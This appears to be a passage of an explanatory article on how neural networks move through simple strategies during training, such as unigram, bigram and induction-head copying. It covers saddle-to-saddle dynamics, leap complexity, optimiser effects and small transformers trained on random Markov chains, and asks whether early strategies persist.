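# How neural networks move through simple strategies during training, and whether the early ones persist

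## Simple strategies in neural networks and what it means to abandon one

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters, which training sets. The final function can be extremely complicated, but networks tend to reach it through simpler ones. Partway through training, a network's predictions often resemble the output of a short rule, and later they resemble the output of a different one. A strategy, or heuristic, is a rule of this kind that turns inputs into predictions and closely describes what the network does at some point in training. For example, a language model, which predicts how a text continues, typically matches the overall frequencies of words first, then the frequencies of word pairs, and only later copies patterns from the text it is given. Researchers want to know why strategies appear in the order they do and what happens to an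 early strategy once the output no longer follows it. Training might erase it, reuse its parameters for something else or leave it in place, and it might return when the network receives an unfamiliar input.

Three simple strategies predict three different next words for the unfinished text "Barack Levine opened the shop at nine. By noon, Barack". A unigram prediction uses only overall word frequency, so it is always "the", the most common English word. "The" makes up 7.14 per cent of the roughly 744 billion word mentions in *English Letter Frequency Counts*, a tally based on Google Books. A bigram prediction also uses the current word. "Obama" often follows "Barack" in English, so the bigram prediction is "Obama". In-context copying uses the passage itself. "Levine" followed "Barack" earlier in the passage, so the prediction is "Levine". A person who understood the passage would probably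 expect a verb instead.

Unigram and bigram predictions are the two smallest cases of n-gram prediction, which estimates the next word from the previous n−1 words by counting. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give the bigram estimate as

P(next word | current word) = count(current word, next word) / count(current word)

and work it through on 9,332 sentences that people put to a restaurant-information system in Berkeley. "Want" occurs 927 times there and "to" follows it 608 times, so the estimated probability of "to" after "want" is 608/927, or 0.66. Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, but the counting is the same.

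### Training, attention and the induction head

Training requires a measure of error, called the loss. For a language model, the loss on one token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. Gradient descent lowers the average loss step by step. At each step, it computes how a slight change in each parameter would affect the loss, then shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces it. During training, researchers save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints. They can then run the same text through checkpoints from, for example, step 1,000 and step 100,000, and find the strategy that best describes the network's output at each. The strategy that best matches the output on inputs like the training data is the dominant strategy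 at that checkpoint.

Most language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and converts the final vector at each position into a score for every possible next token. Within a layer, attention heads carry information from earlier positions to later ones, and a second component transforms the vector at each position separately. Each layer adds its result to a running total. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that this lets researchers break a prediction down into contributions from individual parts.

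Even a transformer with no layers can use one of the three strategies. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes such a model, which converts a token into a vector and the vector directly into scores. It cannot move information between positions, so the best it can do is approximate bigram statistics. Every larger transformer has the same direct path from input to output. There, the path often seems to supply word pairs that no general grammatical rule covers, such as Elhage and colleagues' example of "Barack" followed by "Obama". The bigram knowledge in this path at the end of training may not be what the network learned at the beginning, since gradient descent can change the path at every step.

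In-context copying needs a more complex mechanism, the induction head, which appears only in transformers with at least two attention layers. First, a head in an earlier layer copies information about each token into the next position, so in the example, the position of "Levine" contains information about the "Barack" before it. Then the induction head, in a later layer, starts from the second "Barack", finds the position with matching information, and raises the score of the token there, "Levine". *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) shows both steps in the attention patterns of a two-layer model trained on synthetic sequences. The first-layer head always attends to the previous token, and the second-layer mechanism can respond to any token that repeats.

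*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) defines an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated random sequence of tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, and raise that token's score. Because the sequence is random, a table of n-grams from the training data would not help, but the copying rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training. When Olsson and colleagues switched off induction heads in small models, a technique called ablation, much of the benefit of earlier context disappeared. Their evidence for large models is mainly correlational.

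*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) divides these two steps into five necessary computations: the earlier head attends to the previous token and copies it forward, and the later head reads its inputs from the right places, finds the match and copies the result to the output. If any one breaks, copying stops, but the network may still have the other four. This is one reason to be careful about calling the strategy "abandoned".

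### What makes a strategy simple

A dataset's first-order statistics are averages, such as the mean brightness of each pixel over all pictures of cats. Second-order statistics describe pairs, such as how strongly the brightness of two pixels varies together. Higher-order statistics involve three or more variables, and knowing the averages and pairwise statistics may not be enough to determine them. For example, suppose a label records whether three fair coins show an odd number of heads. Within either class, each coin comes up heads half the time and each pair of coins agrees half the time, so the label can be predicted only from all three coins together.

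Text has the same kinds of statistics. If each token is represented by a vector with a 1 in that token's position and zeros elsewhere, the average of these vectors gives the unigram frequencies, and the average outer product of neighbouring vectors gives the bigram frequencies. Low-order statistics are therefore means, pairwise correlations and, for text, the frequencies of single tokens and short sequences. Networks tend to use these before higher-order statistics, which is called the distributional simplicity bias.

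Order is only one way to rank strategies. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, call a network simple if its output depends on only a few directions in input space. They proved that when a single direction is enough to separate the classes, a network with one hidden layer relies mainly on that direction, even if more complex features would have made it more robust. Work on spectral bias ranks functions by frequency, which is how quickly the output changes as the input changes. Other researchers rank functions by the length of their shortest description. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) reviews work that writes a function of n binary inputs as a string of 2ⁿ outputs and treats the function as simple if the string is compressible.

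Description length can also take the data into account. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) adds the length of a rule's description to the length needed to describe whatever the rule fails to predict. A complicated rule shortens the total only when there is enough data, so learners should move from simple shortcuts to complex features as the dataset grows. Networks did this on a partly synthetic benchmark. But the result concerns dataset size rather than training time, so it applies only by analogy to the order in which a network learns strategies during a single training run.

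Some researchers call a strategy "simple" if networks learn it quickly. This definition can describe which strategies networks learn first but can't explain why, because it makes the claim that networks learn simple strategies first true by definition.

These meanings of "simple" conflict in ordinary cases. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a full bigram table has 2.5 billion entries, while the copying rule can be stated in one sentence. Copying is therefore far simpler by description length, but the bigram table is simpler by order of statistics, and language models learn the bigrams first. The meanings also conflict for the coin label, which has a short description and depends on just three variables, but is a third-order pattern whose value changes whenever any one coin is turned over.

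Experiments can also fail to separate two meanings of "simple". *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports that networks learned from a few low-frequency components of images when a large number of high-frequency components would have predicted the labels better. The components they favoured were both lower in frequency and fewer, so the comparison alone does not show which property mattered. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, raise the possibility that networks may just favour patterns that occur often, and that these may happen to be low-order and low-frequency because of nature or the way people collect data. To test this, an experimenter would have to compare rare low-order patterns with common high-order ones.

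### Four things "abandoned" can mean

Suppose a language model completes the shop text with "Obama" early in training and with "Levine" later. Whether it has abandoned the bigram strategy depends on what "abandoned" means.

In the weakest sense, a network abandons the bigram strategy when that strategy no longer dominates its output. This can happen without any change to the parameters behind the bigram prediction. A transformer's scores are sums, and a lead of 3 in score makes one token about 20 times as probable as another. If the direct path gives "Obama" a lead of 3 over "Levine", and training then builds an induction head that adds 6 to the score of "Levine", then "Levine" becomes about 20 times as probable as "Obama", even though the direct path adds the same amounts as before.

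In a second sense, a network abandons a strategy when the parameters behind it contribute less than they did. The lead that the direct path gives "Obama" might shrink from 3 to 0.5. The final answer would be "Levine" either way, so researchers have to intervene on the network to detect the change. Barez and colleagues describe two scores. Necessity is the share of performance that the network loses when researchers ablate a set of components, and sufficiency is the share that remains when they ablate everything else. Both scores need to be compared with those of random sets of the same size. Even then, a low necessity score could mean either that the components contribute little or that a second set may be able to do the same job.

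The parameters may also stay active but serve another computation. Barez and colleagues cite induction heads that later in training become heads that help a model learn a task from a few examples in its prompt. Conversely, an algorithm can persist while the components that implement it change.

In the strongest sense, a network has abandoned a strategy when nobody can recover it from the parameters any more. A strategy that researchers can still recover, although it no longer dominates the output, is a latent strategy. It is hard to show that a latent strategy is absent, since a failed search may only reflect a weak method. Internal representations drift during training, so a detector fitted to one checkpoint works less well on another even if the information is still there. A search can also produce a false positive. Biderman and colleagues point out that some interpretability methods give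 plausible-looking results on networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing. Anyone who claims to have found a latent strategy should therefore run the same search on an untrained network.

In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained small image classifiers from random starting weights of different sizes and checked whether the finished networks still differed. With plain gradient descent on small batches of data and a low learning rate (that is, small steps), every network fitted at least 99.5 per cent of the training images, but average test accuracy varied by 26.5 percentage points with the size of the starting weights. Extending training from 300 passes through the data to 5,000 left this gap essentially unchanged. Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step for each parameter, reduced it to 4.3 points, and a well-tuned standard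 recipe removed it completely. A network can therefore fit its training data and still be affected by its starting weights, depending on the training recipe. But the size of the starting weights is not a strategy, so these results don't show that early heuristics survive.

An early strategy that survives training is not necessarily useful, either. Biderman and colleagues describe neurons that respond to a single output class. Researchers first thought these neurons were a promising way to understand how networks work, then found that they damaged performance, and later traced their origin to early training.

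### Fallback, resurfacing and backoff

In the transformer whose direct path favours "Obama" by 3 and whose induction head can add 6 to "Levine", the head has nothing to copy when "Barack" appears only once in a text, so "Obama" is again the more likely prediction, by 20 to 1. This is a fallback, meaning simpler behaviour that appears when an input is unfamiliar or the network is uncertain, whatever produces it. If the direct path has held the same bigram knowledge since early in training, it is also resurfacing, the stronger claim that the fallback comes from the parameters that implemented the strategy early on. A network that erased its first bigram parameters and relearned the word pairs in a later layer could produce identical outputs, but this would be fallback without resurfacing.

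Researchers can establish a fallback from a network's outputs alone. They need inputs that differ from the training data (a distribution shift), a simple strategy with exact predictions for those inputs, and rival strategies with different predictions. Establishing resurfacing takes considerably more work. Researchers must find the parameters that carry the strategy at an early checkpoint and confirm by ablation that it depends on them. They must then follow those parameters through training and ablate them in the finished network. If this removes the simple behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, but ablating an equal number of random parameters does not, they have good evidence of resurfacing. Ablation in the finished network alone would locate the source of the fallback but not show when it formed.

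Similar outputs from a barely trained network and a fully trained one are weak evidence that the early strategy has persisted. A predictor that can extract nothing useful from its input minimises its expected loss by predicting the overall token frequencies. A barely trained network is roughly in that position with every text, and a fully trained one may be in it with a meaningless text. Their outputs could therefore agree closely even if they were computed with entirely different parameters.

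Classical n-gram models are designed to fall back on shorter contexts, a method called backoff. Any corpus lacks most of the word sequences that people might write, so a model that relies on long contexts often gets counts of zero. When a sequence is missing from the corpus, the model drops the earliest word and tries again with the shorter context, down to single-word frequencies if necessary. For the shop text, if the corpus lacks "By noon, Barack", the model might use the counts for "Barack" alone. In the simple version that Jurafsky and Martin present, the model also multiplies the score by a fixed factor each time it shortens the context, and a factor of 0.4 has worked well.

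Backoff uses a shorter context only when it finds no match for a longer one, because longer matches give more accurate predictions. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that predicts the next token from the longest ending of the text that occurs anywhere in its corpus. With a corpus of 360 billion tokens, it correctly predicted 47 per cent of the tokens in human-written documents, against 29 per cent for a model limited to five-token sequences. When it could match at least 15 tokens of context, it was right more than 75 per cent of the time.

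The best fallback may also differ from the strategy that was best on its own. "Francisco" is a fairly common word, but it nearly always follows "San", so it is a reasonable guess for a unigram model but a poor one after an unfamiliar word. Kneser–Ney smoothing, a refinement from the 1990s, therefore ranks words for fallback by how many different words they follow. If a neural network's fallback matched these counts better than raw word frequencies, that would suggest that training had shaped it for the purpose rather than preserved an early strategy.

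A backoff model can always return to its simple strategy when needed, because the short-context counts stay in memory unchanged. Interpolation, another classical method, uses a weighted sum of the predictions from long and short contexts every time, so the simple strategy always contributes to the output. A neural network is not explicitly programmed to do either, so researchers have to examine its behaviour and parameters to find out whether it does.

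### What each kind of evidence can show

Researchers can use mathematical models to prove that networks must learn in a certain order and to explain why, but only for networks and data much simpler than real ones. Experiments on artificial sequences are also less realistic, but the experimenter knows exactly what every candidate strategy predicts and can see which one the network follows at each checkpoint. For real images and text, researchers can build test data that preserve the low-order statistics and remove the higher-order ones. If a network does as well on these data as on the originals, it is not yet making much use of higher-order structure.

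All of these methods, like comparisons between language-model checkpoints and n-gram tables, describe what a network computes but not which parameters compute it. Researchers can investigate the parameters through ablation or by searching for subnetworks, which are small subsets of parameters that work when the rest are switched off. Both approaches can reveal latent strategies. Tests on unfamiliar inputs can show that a strategy serves as a fallback. Showing that a strategy has resurfaced requires following the same parameters from an early checkpoint to the finished network's behaviour on such inputs.

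## Mathematical models of why simple solutions come first

The clearest explanation of staged learning comes from linear networks, which multiply their input by one matrix of weights after another, with nothing nonlinear in between. Such a network can only compute what a single matrix could, but its training is more complicated because the effect of changing one layer depends on the weights in the others. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) solved the equations for this training exactly. They found that the network learns the strongest relationship in the data first, then the next strongest, and so on.

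### A linear network that learns in stages

If the network has two weight matrices and its inputs are whitened, meaning they have uncorrelated features with equal variance, then everything the network can learn is in one matrix, which records how each input feature correlates with each output. The singular value decomposition splits this matrix into components. Each component pairs a pattern of inputs with a pattern of outputs, and its strength s is larger when the two vary together more. In data about living things and their properties, a strong component might separate animals from plants, and a weaker one might separate birds from fish.

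If the initial weights are small and line up with the components, each component trains independently. Let b be a component's weight in the first layer and c its weight in the second. The network has then learned an amount a = bc of the component, and the error is lowest when a = s. Gradient descent with very small steps gives

τ db/dt = c(s − a) and τ dc/dt = b(s − a),

where t is training time and τ is a constant that depends on the learning rate. The remaining error, s − a, drives both layers, but the other layer's weight multiplies it each time. If b and c start out equal, they stay equal, so a = b² and

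da/dt = 2a(s − a)/τ.

Growth is slow at first because a is small, then speeds up, and slows again as a approaches s. From a starting value a₀, the network has learned half the component at time (τ/2s) ln(s/a₀ − 1).

For example, if two components have strengths 4 and 1 and both start at 0.001, the network has learned half of the strong one at about 1.04τ and half of the weak one at about 3.45τ. At 1.61τ, it has learned 99 per cent of the strong component but only about 2 per cent of the weak one, which does not reach 10 per cent until 2.35τ. Between 1.61τ and 2.35τ, the error falls very little, and the network behaves almost as if the strong component were the whole task.

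This order depends on having two layers, even though the second layer doesn't let the network compute anything new. With a single layer, the equation is da/dt = (s − a)/τ, so a network that starts near zero has learned the same fraction of every component at any given time, and would have learned half of each at about 0.69τ.

Once a = s for the strong component, its gradient is zero, so it stays fixed while the network adds the weak component. An input that involves only the strong component gets nearly the same output at 2τ as at the end of training. An early solution therefore persists in full in this model. This is a favourable case, though, because the components never conflict. In the shop text, "Obama" and "Levine" compete for the same position, and a linear network with independent components can't be used to predict what happens to an early rule that later training contradicts.

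### Saddle points and plateaus

If both layers of the linear network are zero, both gradients are zero too, because each layer's gradient has the other layer's weights as a factor. This is a saddle point, a parameter setting where the gradient is zero but some direction still lowers the loss. A network with small initial weights starts close to this saddle and leaves it mainly along the strong component, which grows fastest. It then approaches another saddle, where it has learned the strong component and none of the weak one. Training slows near each saddle, so the loss plateaus there and drops in between. Researchers call this pattern saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

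The size of the initial weights determines how distinct the stages are:

| Starting value of a | Half of strong component (s = 4) | Half of weak component (s = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 1.90τ | 6.91τ |
| 0.001 | 1.04τ | 3.45τ |
| 0.1 | 0.46τ | 1.10τ |

With a starting value of 0.1, the network has a tenth of the weak component before training begins, and the two drops merge into one.

People and animals often seem to go through a series of strategies as they learn a task. *Stage-like Emergence of Task Strategies in Animals and in Neural Networks* (Boyd-Meredith, Holobetz and Saxe, 2025) uses saddles to question the common interpretation that they are deliberately testing hypotheses, since gradient descent produces similar stages in networks that have no explicit notion of a strategy.

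Networks other than linear ones also learn this way. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) gives one explanation that covers fully connected, convolutional and attention-based networks. It treats a layer as a sum of units, which may be neurons, convolutional kernels (small filters that scan an image) or attention heads. A solution is simple if the architecture could express it with few units.

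The argument starts from the fact that a wide network can compute the same function as a narrow one. Suppose a network with one hidden neuron has reached the lowest loss it can. If a second neuron is added with the same input weights, and the original output weight is split between the two, the network still computes the same function and its gradient is still zero. The two-neuron network can therefore stall at the best one-neuron solution, which is a saddle under mild conditions. Two neurons with identical weights also stay identical during training, because they receive identical gradients. A network can thus move from one saddle to the next while behaving as though it had only one more neuron than before.

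Real networks do not start with exactly identical neurons, so something has to keep them close to these paths. In linear networks, the data does this because it makes every neuron's weights grow fastest along the strongest component. The weight matrix soon has approximately rank one, so a single neuron could do the same job. In linear self-attention, a simplified form of attention without the usual normalisation, random differences between the heads' starting weights keep the network close to these paths. Each head's weight grows at a rate roughly proportional to its square, so small differences become large. In the simplest such equation, dv/dt = v², a head that starts at 0.010 reaches 1 at t = 99, while a head that starts at 0.008 has reached only 0.038.

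Zhang and colleagues used this distinction to make predictions, and their simulations matched them. Adding heads to linear self-attention shortened the plateaus because the starting values were closer together, while adding neurons to a linear network had little effect. When they made all the components equally strong, the linear network lost every plateau except the initial one, but the attention model kept its plateaus, though they were shorter.

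The distinction also affects how a researcher would look for an early solution in a finished network. In the attention model, a single head carries the first solution, so ablating that head should remove it. In a linear network, each hidden neuron generally carries some of every component. The early solution is still there, but no subset of neurons contains it alone, so a search for a subnetwork could miss it.

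For ReLU networks, whose neurons output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones unchanged, the same measure of simplicity counts the kinks in the function. Proofs about nonlinear networks usually depend on special data, such as classes that a straight line can separate. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) removes that restriction for two-layer networks with small weights. It approximates their training with a simpler function that depends on the data but not on the number of neurons. The approximation is enough to prove that a simplicity bias exists, but not to identify the features the network learns. Transformers trained on random Markov chains also show plateaus, which the next section examines.

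### Staircase functions and leap complexity

Some labels depend on several inputs jointly, like the earlier label that records whether three coins show an odd number of heads. If heads is −1 and tails is +1, this label is the product z₁z₂z₃. Suppose the network sees 100 coins and training has to discover which three matter. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, compare this target with a longer one that uses the same three coins:

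z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃.

The longer target is called a staircase because each term adds one new variable to those before it. Gradient descent learns it far more quickly than the product alone.

This is because early terms make later ones easier to find. Each coin's initial weight is about 1/√d, where d is the number of coins, or about 0.1 here. For the product z₁z₂z₃ alone, the gradient on the first coin's weight is roughly proportional to the other two weights multiplied together, which is about 0.01, so none of the three weights can grow much until the others do. In the staircase, the term z₁ gives the first coin a strong gradient immediately. Once its weight is large, the term z₁z₂ gives the second coin a strong gradient, and then z₁z₂z₃ does the same for the third.

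Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, turned this into a measure called leap complexity. When a target is written as a sum of products, its leap is the largest number of new variables that any product introduces, with the products ordered to make that number as small as possible. The staircase has leap 1, z₁ + z₁z₂z₃ has leap 2, and z₁z₂z₃ alone has leap 3. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a target with leap k takes about d^(k−1) training steps, or about d steps if k is 1, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 100 coins (d = 100), the staircase would take on the order of 100 steps and z₁z₂z₃ alone on the order of 10,000.

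In one experiment, a network of 300 neurons was trained on data with 100 input variables. The target was a sum of four products, of the first 1, 5, 9 and 14 variables. The network learned the products in that order, with a plateau before each new one. The five-variable and nine-variable products each took on the order of d³ steps, where d is the number of input variables, because each introduced four new variables. The time needed to learn a product therefore depended on how many new variables it introduced rather than how many it contained.

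This complicates the idea that networks learn low-order statistics first. They do so here, but partly because learning the low-order terms helps them learn the high-order ones, which take much longer to learn without them. A product of six variables should take about d⁵ steps to learn on its own, but adding the product of three of those variables to the target reduces this to about d². The longer formula is easier to learn, although a ranking by description length would put the shorter one first.

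Linear methods, which adjust only the weights on a fixed set of features, do not benefit from the staircase's simpler terms and need on the order of d³ examples for both the staircase and the three-coin product. The network has an advantage because it can change its features during training. This ability also lets the early solution contribute to the later one, since the weights that first represented z₁ go on to help represent z₁z₂. Parameters can thus be reused for a more complex pattern without losing the simple one, although here, too, the simple terms are part of the correct answer, so removing them would increase the error.

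The general rule is still a conjecture. Abbe and colleagues proved a version of it for two-layer networks learning a representative class of functions of normally distributed inputs. The proof applies when the layers are trained one at a time and the size of the weights is limited, and it excludes some special target functions. It also assumes that the inputs are independent, which is not true of neighbouring pixels or words.

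### The optimal constant solution

A network can lower its loss before it uses the input, by making the same prediction for every example. The best such prediction is the optimal constant solution. If 70 per cent of a dataset's pictures show cats and 30 per cent show dogs, this solution gives every picture a score of 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog". Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) proved in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* that, under certain conditions, deep linear networks with bias terms learn this solution first. A bias term is an adjustable constant that a layer adds to its result, like a weight on an extra input that always equals 1.

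A small example shows how a bias term can make a network start with nearly the same answer for every input. The network receives one of four items (canary, salmon, oak or rose) and must output its properties. Each item shares one property with one other item ("moves" for the animals, "has roots" for the plants) and has one property of its own. The optimal constant solution scores "moves" and "has roots" at 0.5 each and every individual property at 0.25. Without a bias term, the constant component and the contrast between animals and plants have equal strength, √3 on a common scale. The network learns both together, so it separates animals from plants from the start. Adding a bias term gives all four items a shared input feature and raises the constant component's strength to √15. The constant component then grows more than twice as fast as any contrast, so the network initially gives all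 four items almost the same answer.

The general proof uses two tables of similarities between examples, one for inputs and one for labels. It assumes that every entry is positive and that, within each table, every example has the same total similarity to the dataset. A pattern that gives all examples equal weight is then an eigenvector of both tables, meaning that multiplying it by either table changes only its size. By the Perron–Frobenius theorem, a table of positive numbers has only one eigenvector with all positive entries, up to rescaling, and it has the largest eigenvalue. This constant component is therefore the strongest, and the network learns it fastest. If some similarities are zero, another component can be equally strong, as happens for the four items without a bias term.

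The position of the bias term also affects the speed. A bias in the first layer acts through the second layer's weights, so it has little influence while those are small. A bias in the output layer changes the predictions immediately.

Rubruck and colleagues tested the idea in convolutional networks trained on handwritten digits. They gave eight digit classes a hierarchy of labels, with some labels shared by several classes. Early in training, the networks changed their outputs in the same way for every image, and the average output came close to the optimal constant solution before moving away. The same thing happened with small colour photographs, with two unequally sized classes of digits, and with photographs of faces labelled with 40 attributes. The effect did not depend on using squared error as the loss.

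Convolutional networks without bias terms also approached the constant solution, which the linear theory attributes to similarities between the images. To check this, Rubruck and colleagues placed each class of digits in its own region of a larger image, so that different classes had no pixels in common. This removed the early constant phase. Either the architecture or the data can therefore cause the phase, and it is probably common because most image datasets contain such similarities.

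Ten people also learned a version of the task over three days. In each attempt, they saw one of eight planets, tried to choose three plants that belonged to it, and then got feedback. Early on, they became more likely to wrongly choose the plants that belonged to the most planets, just as the networks over-predicted the most common labels. A second group of 46 people, recruited online, learned more slowly but showed the same pattern. Linear networks without bias terms learned the task without making this mistake, so it is not an unavoidable result of the task. The comparison between people and networks is only qualitative, and the experiment can't establish whether the participants' mistake came from similarities between the planets or from something like a bias term.

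The constant component remains in the linear network after training. If the trained four-item network with a first-layer bias receives an input with no item present, the contrasts contribute nothing and the network outputs 80 per cent of the average answer. In this small model, that output comes from the component the network learned first, so it counts as resurfacing. Larger networks also often move towards the constant solution on unfamiliar inputs, as a later section describes, but not necessarily for the same reason.

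### Initial weights, noise and depth

Large random initial weights generally remove the plateaus. The weights then need to change only slightly to fit the data, and the output changes almost linearly with them. This is called the lazy or kernel regime. Simpler solutions can still come first. Abbe and colleagues cite earlier work in which two-layer networks in this regime learned low-frequency parts of a function before high-frequency ones. With weights of intermediate size, Zhang and colleagues found that the plateaus were less distinct but the solutions still became more complex over time. So a smooth loss curve is poor evidence that a network skipped the simple solutions.

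The rank of the initial weights matters as well as their size. Zhang and colleagues also started linear networks with large, low-rank weights, which made the networks behave like narrow ones even though they started far from any saddle. The loss fell quickly at first, and the plateaus came later.

Most of these results describe gradient descent with infinitely small steps and no randomness. Real training estimates each gradient from a few examples, which adds noise. The leap results include this noise, because each step uses a single new example, and the network still learns the terms in sequence. Noise also helps explain the long waits, since a weaker gradient takes more examples to detect. But the theory assumes that no example repeats, while image classifiers are usually trained on each picture many times. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that reusing examples would reduce the number needed,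 and leave the analysis to future work.

For deep nonlinear networks, the firmest results concern the beginning of training. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025) proved that when such networks leave the saddle at zero by the fastest route, the weight matrices of the deeper layers are close to rank one. The guaranteed minimum ratio of a layer's largest singular value to its others grows with the fourth root of the layer's position, so a layer must be sixteen times as deep for that ratio to double. Early layers can be more complex, and in one of their examples the first matrix has rank two. They expect later saddles to follow a similar pattern of gradually increasing complexity, but they have not proved it.

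Their equations also show that small initial weights slow training much more in deeper networks. In a two-layer network, dividing the initial weights by ten adds a fixed amount to the time spent near the first saddle. In a three-layer network, it multiplies that time by about ten, and in a four-layer network by about a hundred.

Some architectures don't fit the theory even with two layers. The tanh function, an S-shaped alternative to ReLU, is nearly linear close to zero, so a tanh network with small weights begins like a linear one. But once the weights grow, proportional neurons no longer act as a single neuron, and Zhang and colleagues think such networks probably don't move from saddle to saddle in general. For deep networks, they prove that the simple solutions are points where training can stall, but they only conjecture how training passes between them.

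### Optimisers that change the order

Developers of large language models now rarely use plain gradient descent. They commonly use Adam, and some have adopted Muon, a faster optimiser that DeepSeek used for its V4 model. Muon changes the update to each weight matrix so that the update's nonzero singular values are all approximately 1. Each component of the update therefore moves the weights by about the same amount, however weak it was before.

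Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, analysed a simplified version of Muon in the two-layer linear network. Each component's weights grow at the same constant speed, so the time needed to learn a component is roughly proportional to the square root of its strength, s. For strengths of 4 and 1, the network finishes the weak component in about half the time it needs for the strong one, and at that point it has learned only a quarter of the strong one. With plain gradient descent, the network nearly finishes the strong component before it has properly begun the weak one. Simplified Muon also avoids the saddles, which explains much of its speed. In linear self-attention, it trains all the heads at once.

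The choice of optimiser can affect the solution a network reaches as well as how it gets there. Dragutinović and colleagues trained linear networks to translate four items from any of seven input formats to any of seven output formats, using only 14 of the 49 format combinations for training. They compared stochastic gradient descent, which estimates gradients from small batches, with a simplified version of Muon. Both fitted the training combinations perfectly, but only the network trained with stochastic gradient descent also handled the other 35. Its hidden layer had approximately rank four, one dimension for each item, whereas simplified Muon produced a more complex solution that had memorised the training combinations. A two-layer transformer trained with the full version of Muon also failed to generalise to new but related data, while one trained with stochastic gradient descent succeeded.

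A slower, more sequential optimiser such as gradient descent favours strong features, which helps only when those features are the right ones. In another experiment, each image contained a handwritten digit and a single bright pixel whose position also indicated the label. The digit was a core feature, which determines the correct label, and the pixel was a spurious feature, which only correlated with the label in the training data. When the pixel was faint, gradient descent relied on the digit for longer than Muon, which began to use the pixel earlier. When the pixel was bright enough to be the stronger feature, gradient descent concentrated on it and Muon did better.

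Evidence about Adam is less direct. In the faint-pixel experiment, gradient descent outperformed both Adam and Muon at its best point, but the theory of Dragutinović and colleagues doesn't cover Adam. Das and colleagues found that Adam made image classifiers less dependent on the size of their starting weights, which suggests that it can weaken one of the conditions behind staged learning. Neither result establishes the order in which Adam learns features.

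Other researchers see a weaker simplicity bias as an advantage. Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization*, studied sharpness-aware minimisation, which computes each gradient at a nearby point where the loss is higher. In linear self-attention, it spread learning time more evenly across features than gradient descent did, and it generalised better. Because this method requires extra computation, they tried to imitate its effect by changing the data. They identified the examples that a small model learned late, then gave larger language models more of them during fine-tuning. With AdamW (a variant of Adam) and Muon, accuracy on mathematical problems rose by up to 18 per cent in relative terms. But extra training on difficult examples could raise accuracy without changing the order in which a model learns features,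 so this improvement is weaker evidence about simplicity bias than the analysis of linear self-attention.

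## Small transformers learning random Markov chains

A Markov chain is a random process in which the probability of each token depends only on the token before it. Its transition matrix lists these probabilities, with one row for each current token. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained small transformers on sequences from Markov chains and drew a new random matrix for every sequence. A network therefore can't do well by memorising matrices and has to estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself. Each simple way of estimating them gives exact predictions, which researchers can compare with the network's.

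Most of the chains had two or three possible tokens, and each sequence was 100 tokens long. For each row of a matrix, all sets of probabilities were equally likely. The main model had two attention layers and no feed-forward layers, the parts of a transformer that process each position separately.

Suppose a sequence with two possible tokens starts A B A B A A B A. Three strategies give different probabilities that B comes next:

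| Strategy | Calculation | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| Unigram | (3 + 1)/(8 + 2) | 0.4 |
| Bigram | (3 + 1)/(4 + 2) | 0.67 |

The unigram strategy counts how often each token has appeared, and here three of the eight tokens are B. Adding one to each count gives some probability to tokens that have not appeared yet. This approximates the best unigram prediction, which has no simple formula for these chains. The bigram strategy estimates the probability that B comes next as (count + 1)/(N + k), where N is the number of earlier transitions from the current token, count is the number of those that led to B, and k is the number of possible tokens. Here the current token is A, and three of the four earlier transitions from A led to B. With long sequences from these random matrices, no strategy does noticeably better than the bigram strategy.

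Both strategies use counts from the sequence itself, whereas the unigram and bigram predictions for the shop text used frequencies from a whole corpus. The bigram strategy here is closer to in-context copying, except that it averages over all the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token. Edelman and colleagues therefore call the mechanism behind it a statistical induction head.

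### From uniform guesses to bigram counts

Edelman and colleagues identified the dominant strategy at each point in training by using the KL divergence to compare the network's predictions with each strategy's. The divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. If a network gave B a probability of 0.42 in the example, its divergence would be about 0.001 from the unigram strategy, 0.013 from the uniform one and 0.13 from the bigram one.

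The network began with nearly uniform predictions. Its loss then fell quickly to that of the unigram strategy, and its outputs came close to that strategy's. After a long plateau, the loss dropped again, to near the best possible value, as the outputs moved from the unigram strategy towards the bigram one. Ten runs with different random seeds went through the same phases, though at different times. In one-layer transformers, the loss never dropped a second time, even with eight times as much training.

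At first, both layers spread their attention evenly, but by the end of training they carried out the two steps of an induction head. In the example, the second layer would attend to the B, B, A and B that followed the first four As.

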